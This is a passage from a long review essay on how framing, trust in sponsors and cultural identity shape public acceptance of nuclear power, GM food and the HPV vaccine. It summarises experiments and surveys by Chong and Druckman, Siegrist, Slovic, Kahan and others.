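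Critics' arguments against nuclear power also predate the 1970s. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that borrows Gamson and Modigliani's method, traces four successive anti-nuclear packages over 34 years, beginning with one called "Pandora's Box", and concludes that much of this rhetoric never appeared in the media. Critical descriptions of nuclear power were therefore in circulation long before most of the public turned against new plants, which shows that having a frame available is not enough to move opinion.

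Supporters' packages also had mixed success. In 2001, with energy costs rising and blackouts in California, the George W. Bush administration began promoting nuclear power as a route to energy independence. After the attacks of 11 September, experts and reporters discussed power plants as terrorist targets, which, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, weakened the appeal of the energy independence package. The package regained ground after 2004 as energy prices climbed. The White House made much the same argument throughout, and its success depended on other events.

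Gamson and Modigliani thought that an interpretive package gains ground if it fits familiar cultural themes, has active sponsors and suits journalists' habits, such as quoting two sides. They did not treat media coverage as the cause of public opinion. They argued that people combine what they read with their own experience and conversations, and that media discourse and public opinion develop side by side. Citing their work as proof that framing decides public opinion therefore goes beyond what they claimed.

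### Nuclear power as a climate remedy

In the early 2000s, British supporters of nuclear power began to present it as part of the answer to climate change. In *Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate*, Bickerstaff, Lorenzoni and colleagues studied how the public received this framing. It ought to be powerful, since it sets a feared technology against a larger threat.

People in focus groups in 2002 resisted the choice between nuclear power and climate change (Poortinga, 2014). A man from Norwich compared it to choosing whether to crash head-on into a truck or into a tree. He said the tree was possibly better, but "I still wouldn't want to do it." Participants strongly disliked nuclear power but would consider it if it helped against climate change and the country looked at alternatives first. The researchers called this attitude "reluctant acceptance".

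A national survey of 1,491 people in autumn 2005 found the same attitude on a larger scale. 54% would accept new nuclear power stations if they helped to tackle climate change, but 78% thought promoting renewable energy was a better way to do it. Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga (2008) concluded in *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!* that acceptance was highly conditional and that very few people would actively prefer nuclear power if they had the choice. Ipsos' press release about the survey, *Attitudes Towards Nuclear Energy And Climate Change* (2006), included a complaint that many decision makers underestimate how sophisticated ordinary people's understanding of energy is.

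The survey did not randomly give some people the question without its climate condition, so we can't tell from the 54% how much the condition added.

People in another survey, in 2010, were shown a statement that began "I don't really like the idea of nuclear power, but I reluctantly accept" and went on to say that Britain would need it for the climate and for a secure energy supply. The responses are difficult to interpret, because somebody who likes nuclear power has no good answer and somebody who agrees may be agreeing mainly with the dislike. In general, people who worried more about climate change were less likely to favour nuclear power, but they were more likely to accept it when they could also say they disliked it.

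The climate frame seems to have given people a reason to tolerate nuclear power without making them like it more. In the weighted sum, it added a positive term and left the negative ones unchanged. Such reluctant acceptance could still matter a good deal in practice. British opposition to nuclear power fell between the start of the century and the Fukushima accident in 2011, while politicians were making the climate argument, though worries about energy supplies were also growing. But this sort of acceptance depends on believing there is no better option. If renewable energy becomes cheap and reliable enough, someone who accepted nuclear power for the sake of the climate can stop accepting it without changing any other view.

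### When frames compete

In most early experiments, each participant read only one side of the argument. Chong and Druckman thought this was a poor model of politics, where opponents usually respond to each other. In 2007 they published experiments that varied both the mix of arguments and their strength.

In one experiment, participants gave their opinion of a proposal to limit a city's outward growth. Other people had already rated how persuasive various arguments were. The strong argument in favour was that the limits would protect open space, and the strong one against was that they would raise housing prices. The weak arguments concerned building a sense of community and whether voters were competent to decide on planning. Chong and Druckman gave different groups different combinations of these arguments, sometimes repeating one, and compared them with a group that had read none.

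Strong arguments moved opinion, but weak ones mostly didn't, even when repeated. When people read two strong arguments on opposite sides, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read nothing. Countering a strong argument with a weak one could push people further towards the strong side. Sniderman and Theriault had similarly found that people who heard about both free speech and violence in connection with the hate group's rally tended to answer in line with their existing values.

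This result seriously weakens the idea that whoever writes the message decides what the public thinks. Framing can still matter a great deal, though, because one side of a debate may have stronger arguments than the other. The result is also close to circular, because researchers identify strong arguments by asking people which ones they find persuasive. Nobody has a good account of what makes a frame strong, which a campaigner or a regulator would want to know in advance.

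Timing also matters. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman presented opposing arguments days or weeks apart, on urban growth and on the Patriot Act, an American law that expanded surveillance after the 2001 attacks. Separated this way, the arguments no longer cancelled out. For most people, the effect of the first had largely faded by the time they read the second, so the second had more influence on their opinions. But people who had formed a considered judgement as they read, some because the researchers had prompted them to, held on to their first opinion and gave less weight to what came later.

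A balanced debate can therefore produce lopsided opinion if the two sides speak at different times. A poll taken the week after one side's campaign may also be a poor predictor of opinion a month later.

### First impressions and later facts

The people who held on to their first opinions matter for new technologies, because the public is introduced to a technology only once. Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied this in 2011 using carbon nanotubes, microscopic carbon cylinders with possible uses in solar cells. Most people knew almost nothing about them. Some participants read that the most important thing about nanotubes was their effect on the cost and supply of energy, others that it was their unknown long-term effect on health. Some of the energy messages included a finding that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells, and some of the health messages included a finding that mice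 injected with large amounts had reacted as they do to asbestos.

The arguments moved opinion in the expected directions, but citing research findings added very little to their effect. Asserting that energy was what mattered worked about as well without a study as with one. When participants evaluated further information about ten days later, those who had come to favour nanotubes thought the favourable facts were stronger and read neutral facts as favourable. Those who had turned against nanotubes did the opposite. A parallel experiment on genetically modified food gave similar results, although people had heard much more about it than about nanotubes.

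This is probably the best evidence for the framing view, because it suggests how a small early influence could last. A person who decides in the first week that a technology is about cheap energy will see later news as confirming it. But the same evidence also weakens the idea that opinion stays open to anyone's influence, because new frames have less effect as people settle into a view. Participants' values also affected their opinions at least as much as the facts did.

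The contradiction with the 2010 experiments is less serious than it looks, because early frames fade if people took them in casually and last if people formed a real opinion from them. It is harder to say which is more common outside an experiment. Someone who half-hears a radio item about a reactor on the way to work presumably takes in its frame casually.

### How much of the effect survives

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. In the more realistic experiments, where frames competed, the effects were small, and effects on behaviour were negligible.

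By convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. If a technology has 50% support and opinions roughly follow a bell curve, a medium shift in its favour would raise support to about 69%, and a small one to about 58%. Even the small shift would win a close referendum, but pollsters can get shifts that large by changing the options in a question.

One-sided experiments therefore overstate the effect of framing in a contested debate, by roughly a factor of two if those conventions are a fair guide. They also overstate it because participants read what the researcher gives them, while many people outside the laboratory would have skipped the article. The finding on behaviour is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to change votes or purchases with a well-chosen phrase, since people can shift a few points on a scale without doing anything differently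 afterwards.

Not every issue is publicly contested, however. In 2016 Wisconsin repealed its restrictions on new nuclear plants. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) draws on interviews with people who did public relations for politicians and the nuclear industry, and describes a concerted effort to frame the repeal and no news coverage of the opposition. One-sided experiments are a reasonable guide to cases like this one. But most residents may never have heard about the repeal, so the case is better evidence of how a law can pass quietly than of how a frame can persuade people.

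Real campaigns repeat their arguments many times, but repetition only partly restores the larger effects. Repeating a weak argument did little in the 2007 experiments. But Druckman, Jordan Fein and Thomas Leeper found in 2012 that repetition can make an early frame last. Their participants read one side's argument about health care, and weeks later the other side's. Without repetition, the later argument tended to prevail, as in the 2010 experiments. When participants saw the first argument several more times in between, they stuck with it and rejected the later one.

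The researchers also let some participants choose what to read in the meantime. These people picked articles that agreed with what they already thought, in effect repeating the frame to themselves, and they held to the first argument about as firmly as those who had been shown it repeatedly. A sponsor who reaches people first with a strong argument may therefore not need to pay for all the repetition. Once people have started choosing their own reading, a later sponsor will find it much harder to reach them, however good the wording is.

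## The view that trust in the sponsor decides, with genetically modified food as its main case

Framing has little effect when people don't trust the source. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave students an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that stressed either free speech or public safety. Some students thought it came from the *New York Times*, others from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frame shifted opinion among students who thought they were reading the *Times* and had no detectable effect on the rest. In a companion experiment on government help for the poor, frames worked when students thought they came from Colin Powell, a retired general whom most Americans respected, but not when students thought they came from Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show.

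Both pairs are extreme, so it is hard to tell from them how much less effect a frame has when it comes from an ordinary company or ministry. But they suggest that a frame works only if its source is credible. The trust view, which builds on this, is that when people can't check a technology for themselves, their opinion of it depends largely on their opinion of whoever runs it.

### Judging whoever is in charge

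A shopper can't taste whether biscuits contain genetically modified (GM) soya. Reading the safety studies would take weeks, and the shopper would then mostly be deciding whether to believe the scientists. It is quicker to ask whether the company has been honest before and whether the regulator would stand up to it. This may also be more accurate, because the danger from many technologies depends on the people in charge. A nuclear reactor, for example, is more dangerous when its operators are careless.

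Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, call this shortcut the trust heuristic. If one source blames cucumbers for a food poisoning outbreak and another blames sprouts, people tend to follow the source they trust more.

The argument seems to imply that people rely on trust most when they know least. Michael Siegrist, a Swiss psychologist who has done much of the research on this subject, and George Cvetkovich reported this pattern in 2000 after asking 90 American students about 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit, but only for hazards they felt they knew little about.

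Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with all the original hazards and eight more. Their 1,070 participants were mostly students in Germany and the Netherlands and online workers in the United States. Trust was still associated with lower perceived risk, but the link was slightly stronger where people felt well informed. One standard deviation more trust was associated with 0.18 standard deviations less perceived risk at high levels of knowledge, and 0.15 less at low levels.

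So feeling ignorant doesn't seem to be what makes people fall back on trust. A lack of personal control may be a better explanation. Pauer and colleagues found that trust had a slightly stronger link with perceived risk when people had less control over a hazard than they wanted (0.13, against 0.10 when they had more). The difference is tiny and the researchers had not specified the analysis in advance, so the finding is tentative. Still, it suggests a more plausible version of the trust view, in which people rely on trust because they depend on somebody else to keep a technology safe, even if they know a good deal about it.

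### Shared values and past performance

"Trust" covers at least two attitudes, and a company can have one without the other. In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003), Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher use the word only for reliance based on a sense of shared values, and call reliance based on past performance "confidence". A smoker can be confident that a tobacco company will make every cigarette the same and still not trust its advice about cancer.

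Confidence and trust respond to different evidence. A clean safety record should raise confidence in a company, but it does little to show whose interests the company serves. In experiments published in 2006, Earle and Siegrist found that when people thought a moral question was at stake, they interpreted an organisation's performance in light of its values. An admirer would credit good management for a year without accidents, while an opponent might suspect luck or concealment.

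When a technology is new, people judge its sponsor mostly on values, because the sponsor has no record with that technology yet. When the American agrochemical company Monsanto began exporting GM soya, Europeans had no decades of safe eating to look back on, but they could look at the company's history in industrial chemicals, which included the defoliant Agent Orange.

Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, define social trust as the willingness to rely on those who manage a technology or another matter that affects public health and safety. This definition covers regulators as well as companies, so a person who distrusts Monsanto may still accept its soya if a regulator whose values they share has approved it.

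### How trust is supposed to produce acceptance

Siegrist set out the causal model in another paper of 2000, using a survey of 1,001 people in Switzerland about gene technology. Trust in the institutions that use the technology raises its perceived benefit and lowers its perceived risk, and those two perceptions determine acceptance. If T is trust, B perceived benefit, R perceived risk and A acceptance, a simple version is:

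B = aT

R = −bT

A = cB − dR = (ac + bd)T

Researchers estimate a, b, c and d, which are all positive, from the survey. As an invented example, let a be 0.6, b 0.5, c 0.6 and d 0.2. Someone one standard deviation more trusting than average would then be 0.46 standard deviations more accepting, and 0.36 of that would come through perceived benefit.

There is no direct path from trust to acceptance. A shopper may trust a GM food company completely and still see no point in its product. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, so they gave shoppers little reason to accept even a small risk. Perceived benefit also mattered for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. According to Bearth and Siegrist, the fall in acceptance was more closely linked to a fall in perceived benefits than to a rise in perceived risks, as politicians promised that renewable energy could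 replace nuclear power quickly and cheaply.

Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth added an earlier step, in which shared values produce the trust. Their model fitted Zürich students' answers about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweeteners. When they controlled for trust, the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit weakened. Trust therefore offers a different explanation for this link, which Finucane and colleagues attributed to a general good or bad feeling. People who trust the nuclear industry may believe it about both safety and usefulness.

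### Losing trust and regaining it

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that a single scandal can more or less destroy trust, which would make it a poor foundation for acceptance. He asked 103 students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how strongly each of 45 news events would affect their trust in its managers. Some events were favourable, such as a year without reported safety problems, and others were unfavourable, such as officials covering up a problem.

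The bad news had much more effect. Only one favourable event came close, the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic gave several reasons for the difference. Bad events are more visible, since an accident has a date and a place, and people find sources of bad news more believable. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people who distrust a company avoid the contact that might change their minds. He blamed the conflicts over risk on a system that steadily destroys trust, and explicitly not on public ignorance.

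This kind of asymmetry needn't be a bias. Suppose a well-run plant gets through a year without a reported problem 99% of the time, and a badly run one 90% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should, after one quiet year, put the chance that the plant is well run at about 52%. If there is a reported problem that year instead, the chance should fall to about 9%, and it would take roughly 24 quiet years to get back to 50%. A quiet year is weak evidence because badly run plants mostly have quiet years too. The same reasoning applies to any technology whose worst failures are rare, including frontier AI.

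The comparison also wasn't entirely fair, because a cover-up is a serious, specific event, while many of the favourable items were routine or vague. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry was larger for specific events than for general policies, and larger for nuclear power than for a less frightening industry. The students in Slovic's study were also predicting how they would react, which people don't always do well.

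*Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) examined the question for GM food, using a survey of 396 people in Britain. Bad news again had more effect overall than good news. But the effect depended on what people already thought of GM food, and supporters gave more weight to good news than opponents did. Where most people start out opposed, as in Britain at the time, some of what looks like fragile trust may therefore be ordinary opposition. The Swiss panel before and after Fukushima is also evidence against extreme fragility, since people who had trusted the industry more than others did before the accident still trusted it more afterwards.

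### How Europe came to reject GM food

Europeans did not reject GM food as soon as it appeared. Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, describes how two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a purée of GM tomatoes in February 1996. They labelled it clearly, handed out leaflets and samples in advance, and priced it about 10% below the average purée. Sales rose quickly, then dropped once the promotion stopped, but the public stayed calm and nobody tried to have the purée withdrawn.

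In November of that year the new American soya harvest reached European ports. It included Monsanto's Roundup Ready variety, which tolerates the company's weedkiller, mixed with ordinary beans. No one had warned European buyers. Soya goes into a large share of processed food. Many people saw the shipments as an attempt to leave Europe no choice but to accept the crop, and campaign groups alerted the press.

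The contrast between the purée and the soya is probably the best historical evidence for the trust view, because the technology, the country and the year were the same. What differed was who had been open about it and whether shoppers could avoid it. (The purée was also cheaper, so the buyer got something out of it.)

The usual explanation for the European reaction gives a larger role to BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister fed his young daughter a burger on camera. In March 1996 the government admitted that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in people. After that, people had less trust in official assurances about food.

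The timing fits this explanation badly. In Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, 67% of British respondents with an opinion supported encouraging GM food in autumn 1996, more than six months after the announcement about BSE. Support fell to 47% in 1999 and was 46% in 2002. In France, support fell from 54% to 35% and then to 30% in the same years. Between the first two surveys, support fell furthest in Greece, from 49% to 19%, although Greece had no BSE epidemic.

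BSE may have left people ready to distrust the next assurance without immediately turning them against GM food. But it can't be the main cause across the continent. Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain during the dispute, told Reuters Events that the BSE explanation is "extraordinarily Anglo-centric". He says that unease about industrial food had been growing for a decade and that Greenpeace won because it was right about GM. He has an interest in that account, but the Greek figures support his first point.

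From 1997, European law required labels on novel foods containing GM soya or maize. In September 1998, Nestlé launched its Butterfinger bar in Germany with a GM label, as a test. Two other manufacturers cancelled similar launches at the last moment. Greenpeace picketed shops that stocked the bar. Scholderer reports that within the week most European retail chains had announced that they would not sell GM food until its safety was certain and customers clearly wanted it.

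Two scientific disputes added to the alarm. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a researcher in Aberdeen, announced that GM potatoes had harmed rats, although his data did not support the conclusion. In May 1999 American scientists reported in *Nature* that pollen from GM maize might poison the larvae of monarch butterflies. The following month, five governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no GM food for marketing until May 2004. Meanwhile, the British government sponsored a national debate, GM Nation?, on whether to grow GM crops.

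It is difficult to infer public acceptance of GM food from what Europeans bought, because retailers had removed the choice for most of them. The supermarkets were guessing at what their customers wanted, and may also have been protecting their own reputations. Surveys later confirmed that the public was opposed. In 2010, 23% of people across the European Union agreed that GM food should be encouraged and 61% disagreed.

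### Monsanto's advertising campaign

In the summer of 1998, Monsanto tried to win over the British public by spending £1 million on newspaper advertisements aimed at the better-off, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. The advertisements explained the case for biotechnology and gave contact details for groups that opposed it. When Monsanto first hired an agency, Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* warned that the company could frighten people who had not been worried.

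That November, Greenpeace obtained memos that the American pollster Stan Greenberg had apparently written for Monsanto. According to FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998), the share of Britons who found GM ingredients unacceptable had "skyrocketed" from 35% to 51% in a year. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, gives the earlier figure as 38%, dates the surveys to October 1997 and September 1998, and reports that the share who were extremely negative rose from 20% to a third. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* found a palpable "sense of despair" in the memo.

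A Greenpeace report, *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say “No!” to Genetically Engineered Products*, calls the campaign "disastrous". The campaign certainly failed to stop the decline in British support, but these polls can't show that it made the decline worse. They have no comparison group that the advertisements didn't reach. Pusztai's announcement and a newspaper article by the Prince of Wales attacking GM crops also came between the two surveys.

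Scholderer reports product-choice experiments in which every strategy for communicating the benefits of GM food made consumers less likely to choose it. A plausible reason is that any message reminds people of the attitude they already hold, which in Europe was mostly negative. If so, a more trusted sponsor wouldn't have helped much, which would count against the view that trust in the sponsor decides acceptance.

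Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, came to see the company's manner as the problem. Speaking by satellite to a Greenpeace conference in London in October 1999, he conceded that people had taken the company's enthusiasm for condescension or arrogance. At the same event, Melchett accused Monsanto of "bullying" an anxious public, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Genetically Modified Food Debate*. In the terms of Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, Shapiro was admitting a failure of trust, whereas more evidence that the soya was safe would have addressed only confidence.

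### The American comparison

Americans were eating the same soya with far less protest. George Gaskell, Martin Bauer and colleagues compared European and American attitudes in *Science* in 1999, using surveys from 1996 and 1997. Europeans did slightly better on textbook questions about genetics, so ignorance could not explain their opposition. They were more likely to hold alarming beliefs about GM food, such as that eating it could alter a person's genes. They also trusted their public authorities much less than Americans trusted the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration.

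The trust view predicts this pattern, but the comparison covers only two publics, and they differed in many other ways. The surveys also used different wording to measure trust. American farmers grew the crops and benefited from them. Perhaps most importantly, American law did not require a label, and many Americans did not know they were eating GM food. Some tolerated it only because they had not noticed it, which is a weak form of acceptance and a poor test of trust.

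### Whether trust is cause or consequence

All this evidence has a common weakness. People who trust Monsanto tend to accept GM food, but they may trust the company because they already like GM food. Richard Eiser, Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer made a similar argument in 2002. On their "associationist" view, a person's statements about a technology's risks, its benefits and the honesty of its regulators all express a general attitude to the technology.

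Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the two accounts in 2005 on three sets of British survey data about GM food. They concluded that trust was an indicator of how acceptable people found the food and did not determine it. They checked which correlations disappeared when they held another variable constant. Suppose general attitude correlates at 0.6 with trust and at −0.7 with perceived risk. If attitude fully explains both, trust and perceived risk should correlate at −0.42, the product of the two, and that correlation should vanish among people with the same attitude.

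The trouble is that several causal orders leave the same trace:

| Causal order | Correlation that vanishes |
|---|---|
| Trust → perceived risk → acceptance | Trust with acceptance, among people who see equal risk |
| Acceptance → perceived risk → trust | Trust with acceptance, among people who see equal risk |
| General attitude → trust, and general attitude → perceived risk | Trust with perceived risk, among people with the same attitude |
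| Trust → general attitude → perceived risk | Trust with perceived risk, among people with the same attitude |

A survey taken at one time can therefore count against Siegrist's proposed causal chain, but it can't rule out that trust came first and shaped the general attitude. The same limit applies to the finding that the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit weakens when researchers hold trust constant. A model's good fit to a set of correlations is much weaker evidence for the causal directions it assumes than it may seem.

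Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) report an experiment with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*. They measured the consumers' attitudes, then gave them information about GM beer or yoghurt attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. The information hardly changed attitudes, regardless of the source. But people's earlier attitudes to GM food predicted how much they trusted the source.

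This result is strong evidence against the idea that a better-liked messenger could have persuaded Europeans to accept GM food. It is weaker evidence against the wider trust view. Most participants had already seen years of headlines about GM food, so one leaflet from an unfamiliar association was unlikely to change their views much. Trust in a leaflet's source also differs from trust in the company that breeds the crop or the regulator that approves it. Shoppers depend on the company and the regulator, and the experiment did not vary trust in either.

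Some experiments have varied who develops the technology. Christine Critchley, an Australian psychologist, reported in 2008 that people trusted stem cell researchers at a public university more than those at a private company, partly because they expected the public to benefit more from the university's work. That supports the trust view, although part of the difference may reflect a sensible guess about who would get the results. Public sponsorship doesn't guarantee acceptance, however. Greenpeace campaigned against Golden Rice, a GM crop that publicly funded scientists developed to prevent vitamin A deficiency in poor countries.

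To separate cause from consequence, a study would need to change trust in the sponsor without changing anything else that bears on the risk. Researchers could give one group of participants the same description of a technology they had never heard of, so that earlier attitudes would not interfere. They would then randomly vary the sponsor's conduct in an unrelated matter, such as whether it had paid its taxes, and measure perceived risk. A cover-up of safety problems would be a bad choice because it is direct evidence of danger. Other participants would all read the same account of the sponsor but different facts about the technology's benefits, and then rate how much they trusted the sponsor. If both manipulations worked, causation would run in both directions, and the researchers could compare the sizes of the effects.

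The closest study to the first half of this design is *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), which used invented news stories about a government agency and a local hazard. In its first two experiments, readers rated the risk higher after stories about distrustful, contentious public meetings than after stories about calm ones, even though the risk information was the same. Conduct can evidently affect perceived risk, at least when the hazard is new to the reader. However, a crowd of angry neighbours is itself a warning sign, so the stories may have affected more than readers' trust in the agency.

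Siegrist's position has become more cautious since he proposed the model. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. He also accepts that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes. That seems right, and the GM evidence suggests one reason why the importance of trust varies. Trust probably has the most influence while people are still forming an attitude. Once they have one, it affects how they see everyone involved.

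### What labels did in Vermont

American opponents of mandatory labels on GM food had long argued that a label would look like a warning and frighten shoppers. Vermont provided a test in July 2016, when it became the first state to require the labels. Congress overrode the law within weeks, but by then many manufacturers had changed their packaging.

Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk published the results in *Science Advances* in 2018. They compared how opposition to GM food changed in Vermont and in the rest of the country after the labels appeared. Subtracting the change elsewhere from Vermont's should remove the effect of anything that happened nationwide, such as a news story. On this measure, the labels reduced opposition in Vermont by 19%.

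Kolodinsky and Lusk suggested that labels give people a sense of control, which fits the lead Pauer and colleagues later found for control. Trust may have improved too, since a company that discloses an ingredient no longer appears to be hiding it. The study tested neither explanation. It also covers one small state, where the end of a long political fight over labelling may have calmed people as much as the labels did.

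The German Butterfinger also carried a label, and within days it became the target of a national protest. Vermont's shoppers saw labels nearly twenty years later, on many familiar products at once, after eating the ingredients for most of that time. A label on a single new product from a distrusted industry mainly helps campaigners identify what to protest against.

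## The view that group identity decides, with vaccines as its main case

People tend to trust those who seem to share their values, so the same announcement from a regulator may reassure one household and alarm a neighbouring one with different values. On the identity view, most lasting disputes over risk arise this way. People take their view of a danger from those whose way of life they share, and they judge the evidence, the experts and the sponsor in ways that fit that view.

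This would explain a pattern that the other three views don't easily explain. Americans who think climate change is dangerous are more likely than other Americans to think that private guns make a neighbourhood less safe. Climate science has no bearing on gun safety, and people hear about the two subjects from different experts. The most likely link is that both beliefs are common in some social circles and rare in others.

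Going along with the group can also be sensible. One person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. A clever person may be better at defending the group's position. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, the psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012 that Americans with opposing values disagreed more about climate risks if they were good at science and mathematics. If ignorance had caused the disagreement, it should have been smaller among these people.

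### Two scales of values

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people notice the dangers that support their preferred way of organising society. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* presents cultural cognition as one way of testing this theory. This approach adds a measure of each person's values and looks for the psychological mechanisms that connect those values to beliefs about risk.

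The measure has two scales. The first, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, concerns whether people's rights and duties should depend on characteristics such as sex and class. The second, from individualism to communitarianism, concerns whether people should look after themselves without interference or the community should take responsibility for them. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) uses 12 statements to measure the first scale and 18 to measure the second. For example, agreeing that many social problems come from the decline of the traditional family moves a person's score towards hierarchy.

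For most industrial hazards, the theory predicts that egalitarian communitarians will see the most danger, because they already associate commerce with selfishness and inequality. It predicts that individualists will play down the danger because acknowledging it invites restrictions on markets, and that hierarchists will do so because it reflects badly on the people in charge.

The hierarchists and individualists who shrug off nuclear power should worry about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). HPV spreads through sex and causes nearly all cervical cancer, so doctors want to vaccinate girls before they become sexually active. To a hierarchist, requiring the vaccine for schoolgirls can look like approval of sex outside marriage. An individualist may object to the requirement itself. Differences in how fearful people are in general would not explain this reversal.

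However, the theory's predictions depend on what a technology symbolises, which researchers have to decide for each case. This was easy for the HPV vaccine because religious conservatives and women's groups had already taken opposite sides in public. Predicting the sides for a technology that nobody had yet argued about would be a harder test.

### Values and party cues

Party cues are a simpler influence, since a voter can follow one without knowing anything else about the policy. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, who also worked on the HPV study, showed this in 2003 with welfare proposals. Without information about the parties, liberal students preferred a generous programme and conservative students a strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the proposal, they mostly followed their own party, even when that meant liberals backing the strict programme. Most believed they had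 judged the proposal on its content.

In the United States, cultural values and party overlap so much that the two explanations usually predict the same thing. Their predictions differ when a leader backs something that supporters' values incline them to reject. Supporters should follow the leader if party cues decide their view, but ignore the leader or start to question the leader's loyalty if values decide it. Cultural cognition can also operate before any politician has spoken, as long as people can tell what sort of person is on each side.

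### The HPV experiment

In 2007, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,538 American adults about the risks and benefits of vaccinating all girls against HPV. They combined seven answers into a score from 1 to 4, where a higher score meant more risk relative to benefit. Everyone first read that some public health experts favoured universal vaccination and others opposed it. What came next varied:

1. 254 people went straight to the questions.
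2. 252 people read an argument from each side, with no names attached. The argument in favour said that the vaccine protected against the types of HPV behind 70% of cervical cancers and that regulators had certified it as safe. The argument against said that cervical cancer was rare, that vaccinated girls might take more sexual risks, and that side effects could still emerge.
3. 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each with a photograph of a professor and a list of his books.

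The four professors were fictional, and each represented one combination of values. All were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the result. The hierarchical individualist had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. One of the egalitarian communitarian's books was about fixing corporate America. The researchers had refined the photographs and titles until other people reliably guessed the intended values. They then assigned professors to arguments at random, which gave 12 possible pairings.

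To measure how close a participant was to each professor, they treated the two scales as the axes of a map. If a participant scores H and I for hierarchy and individualism, and people attribute the scores h and i to a professor, the distance between them is

d = √((H − h)² + (I − i)²)

A participant's "cultural affinity" with the professor who opposed vaccination is the participant's distance from the professor who supported it minus their distance from the opponent. The higher this number, the more the participant has in common with the opponent compared with the supporter.

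These are the estimated scores for the two groups that the researchers expected to differ most.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no names | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Both arguments, from the expected professors | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both arguments, professors reversed | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
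| Both arguments, professors equally close | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Balanced information pushed the groups apart, and they moved further apart when each argument came from the kind of professor people would expect to make it. When the professors swapped sides, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. This is the best evidence for the identity view, because the arguments stayed the same and only the speakers' apparent values changed.

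The table shows that the arguments themselves also mattered, since both groups became more worried after reading them. A typical hierarchical individualist's score rose by 0.71 after reading the anonymous arguments, about twice the 0.34 difference that swapping the professors made. For egalitarian communitarians, the two effects were about equal.

The table calls for some caution because its last three rows are predictions from a statistical model, and the expected and reversed rows are for the greatest possible difference in closeness to the two professors. The people in the last three rows also took part in August, while those in the first two took part in April. Comparisons among the last three rows are therefore safer than comparisons across the whole table.

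Kahan and colleagues did not recommend recruiting unexpected advocates to calm a dispute. People who suspect that one side arranged the debate may conclude that that side has the weaker case. The researchers preferred to have people of varied values on both sides, as in the last row. That seems more honest, but the gap of 0.50 is hardly smaller than the 0.57 that the anonymous arguments produced. A varied panel may keep the speakers from making a division worse but do little to reduce it.

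### Criticisms of cultural cognition

Some of the statements that measure values are close to political opinions. We learn little from finding that someone who dislikes the government telling people what to do also dislikes a vaccine requirement. The psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in 2015 that this makes the theory partly circular. Douglas herself objected that Kahan's version modelled values too closely on American politics and was unfair to hierarchists.

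The two value scales also explain little of the variation in scores. Among people who read no arguments or anonymous ones, they accounted for 7% of it. Adding whether a person had read the arguments raised this to 16%, and letting the arguments' effect vary with a person's values raised it to 17%. In the experiment with the professors, values and affinity together explained 7%. Sjöberg criticized the psychometric model for explaining only 20%, which is more than any of these figures. However, a modest average difference between large groups can still decide a vote in a legislature.

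Kahan argues that people judge evidence in a way that protects their standing in a group, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The hardest criticism to settle is that people who only want the truth can also disagree more after hearing the same debate, so greater disagreement alone doesn't establish that motive.

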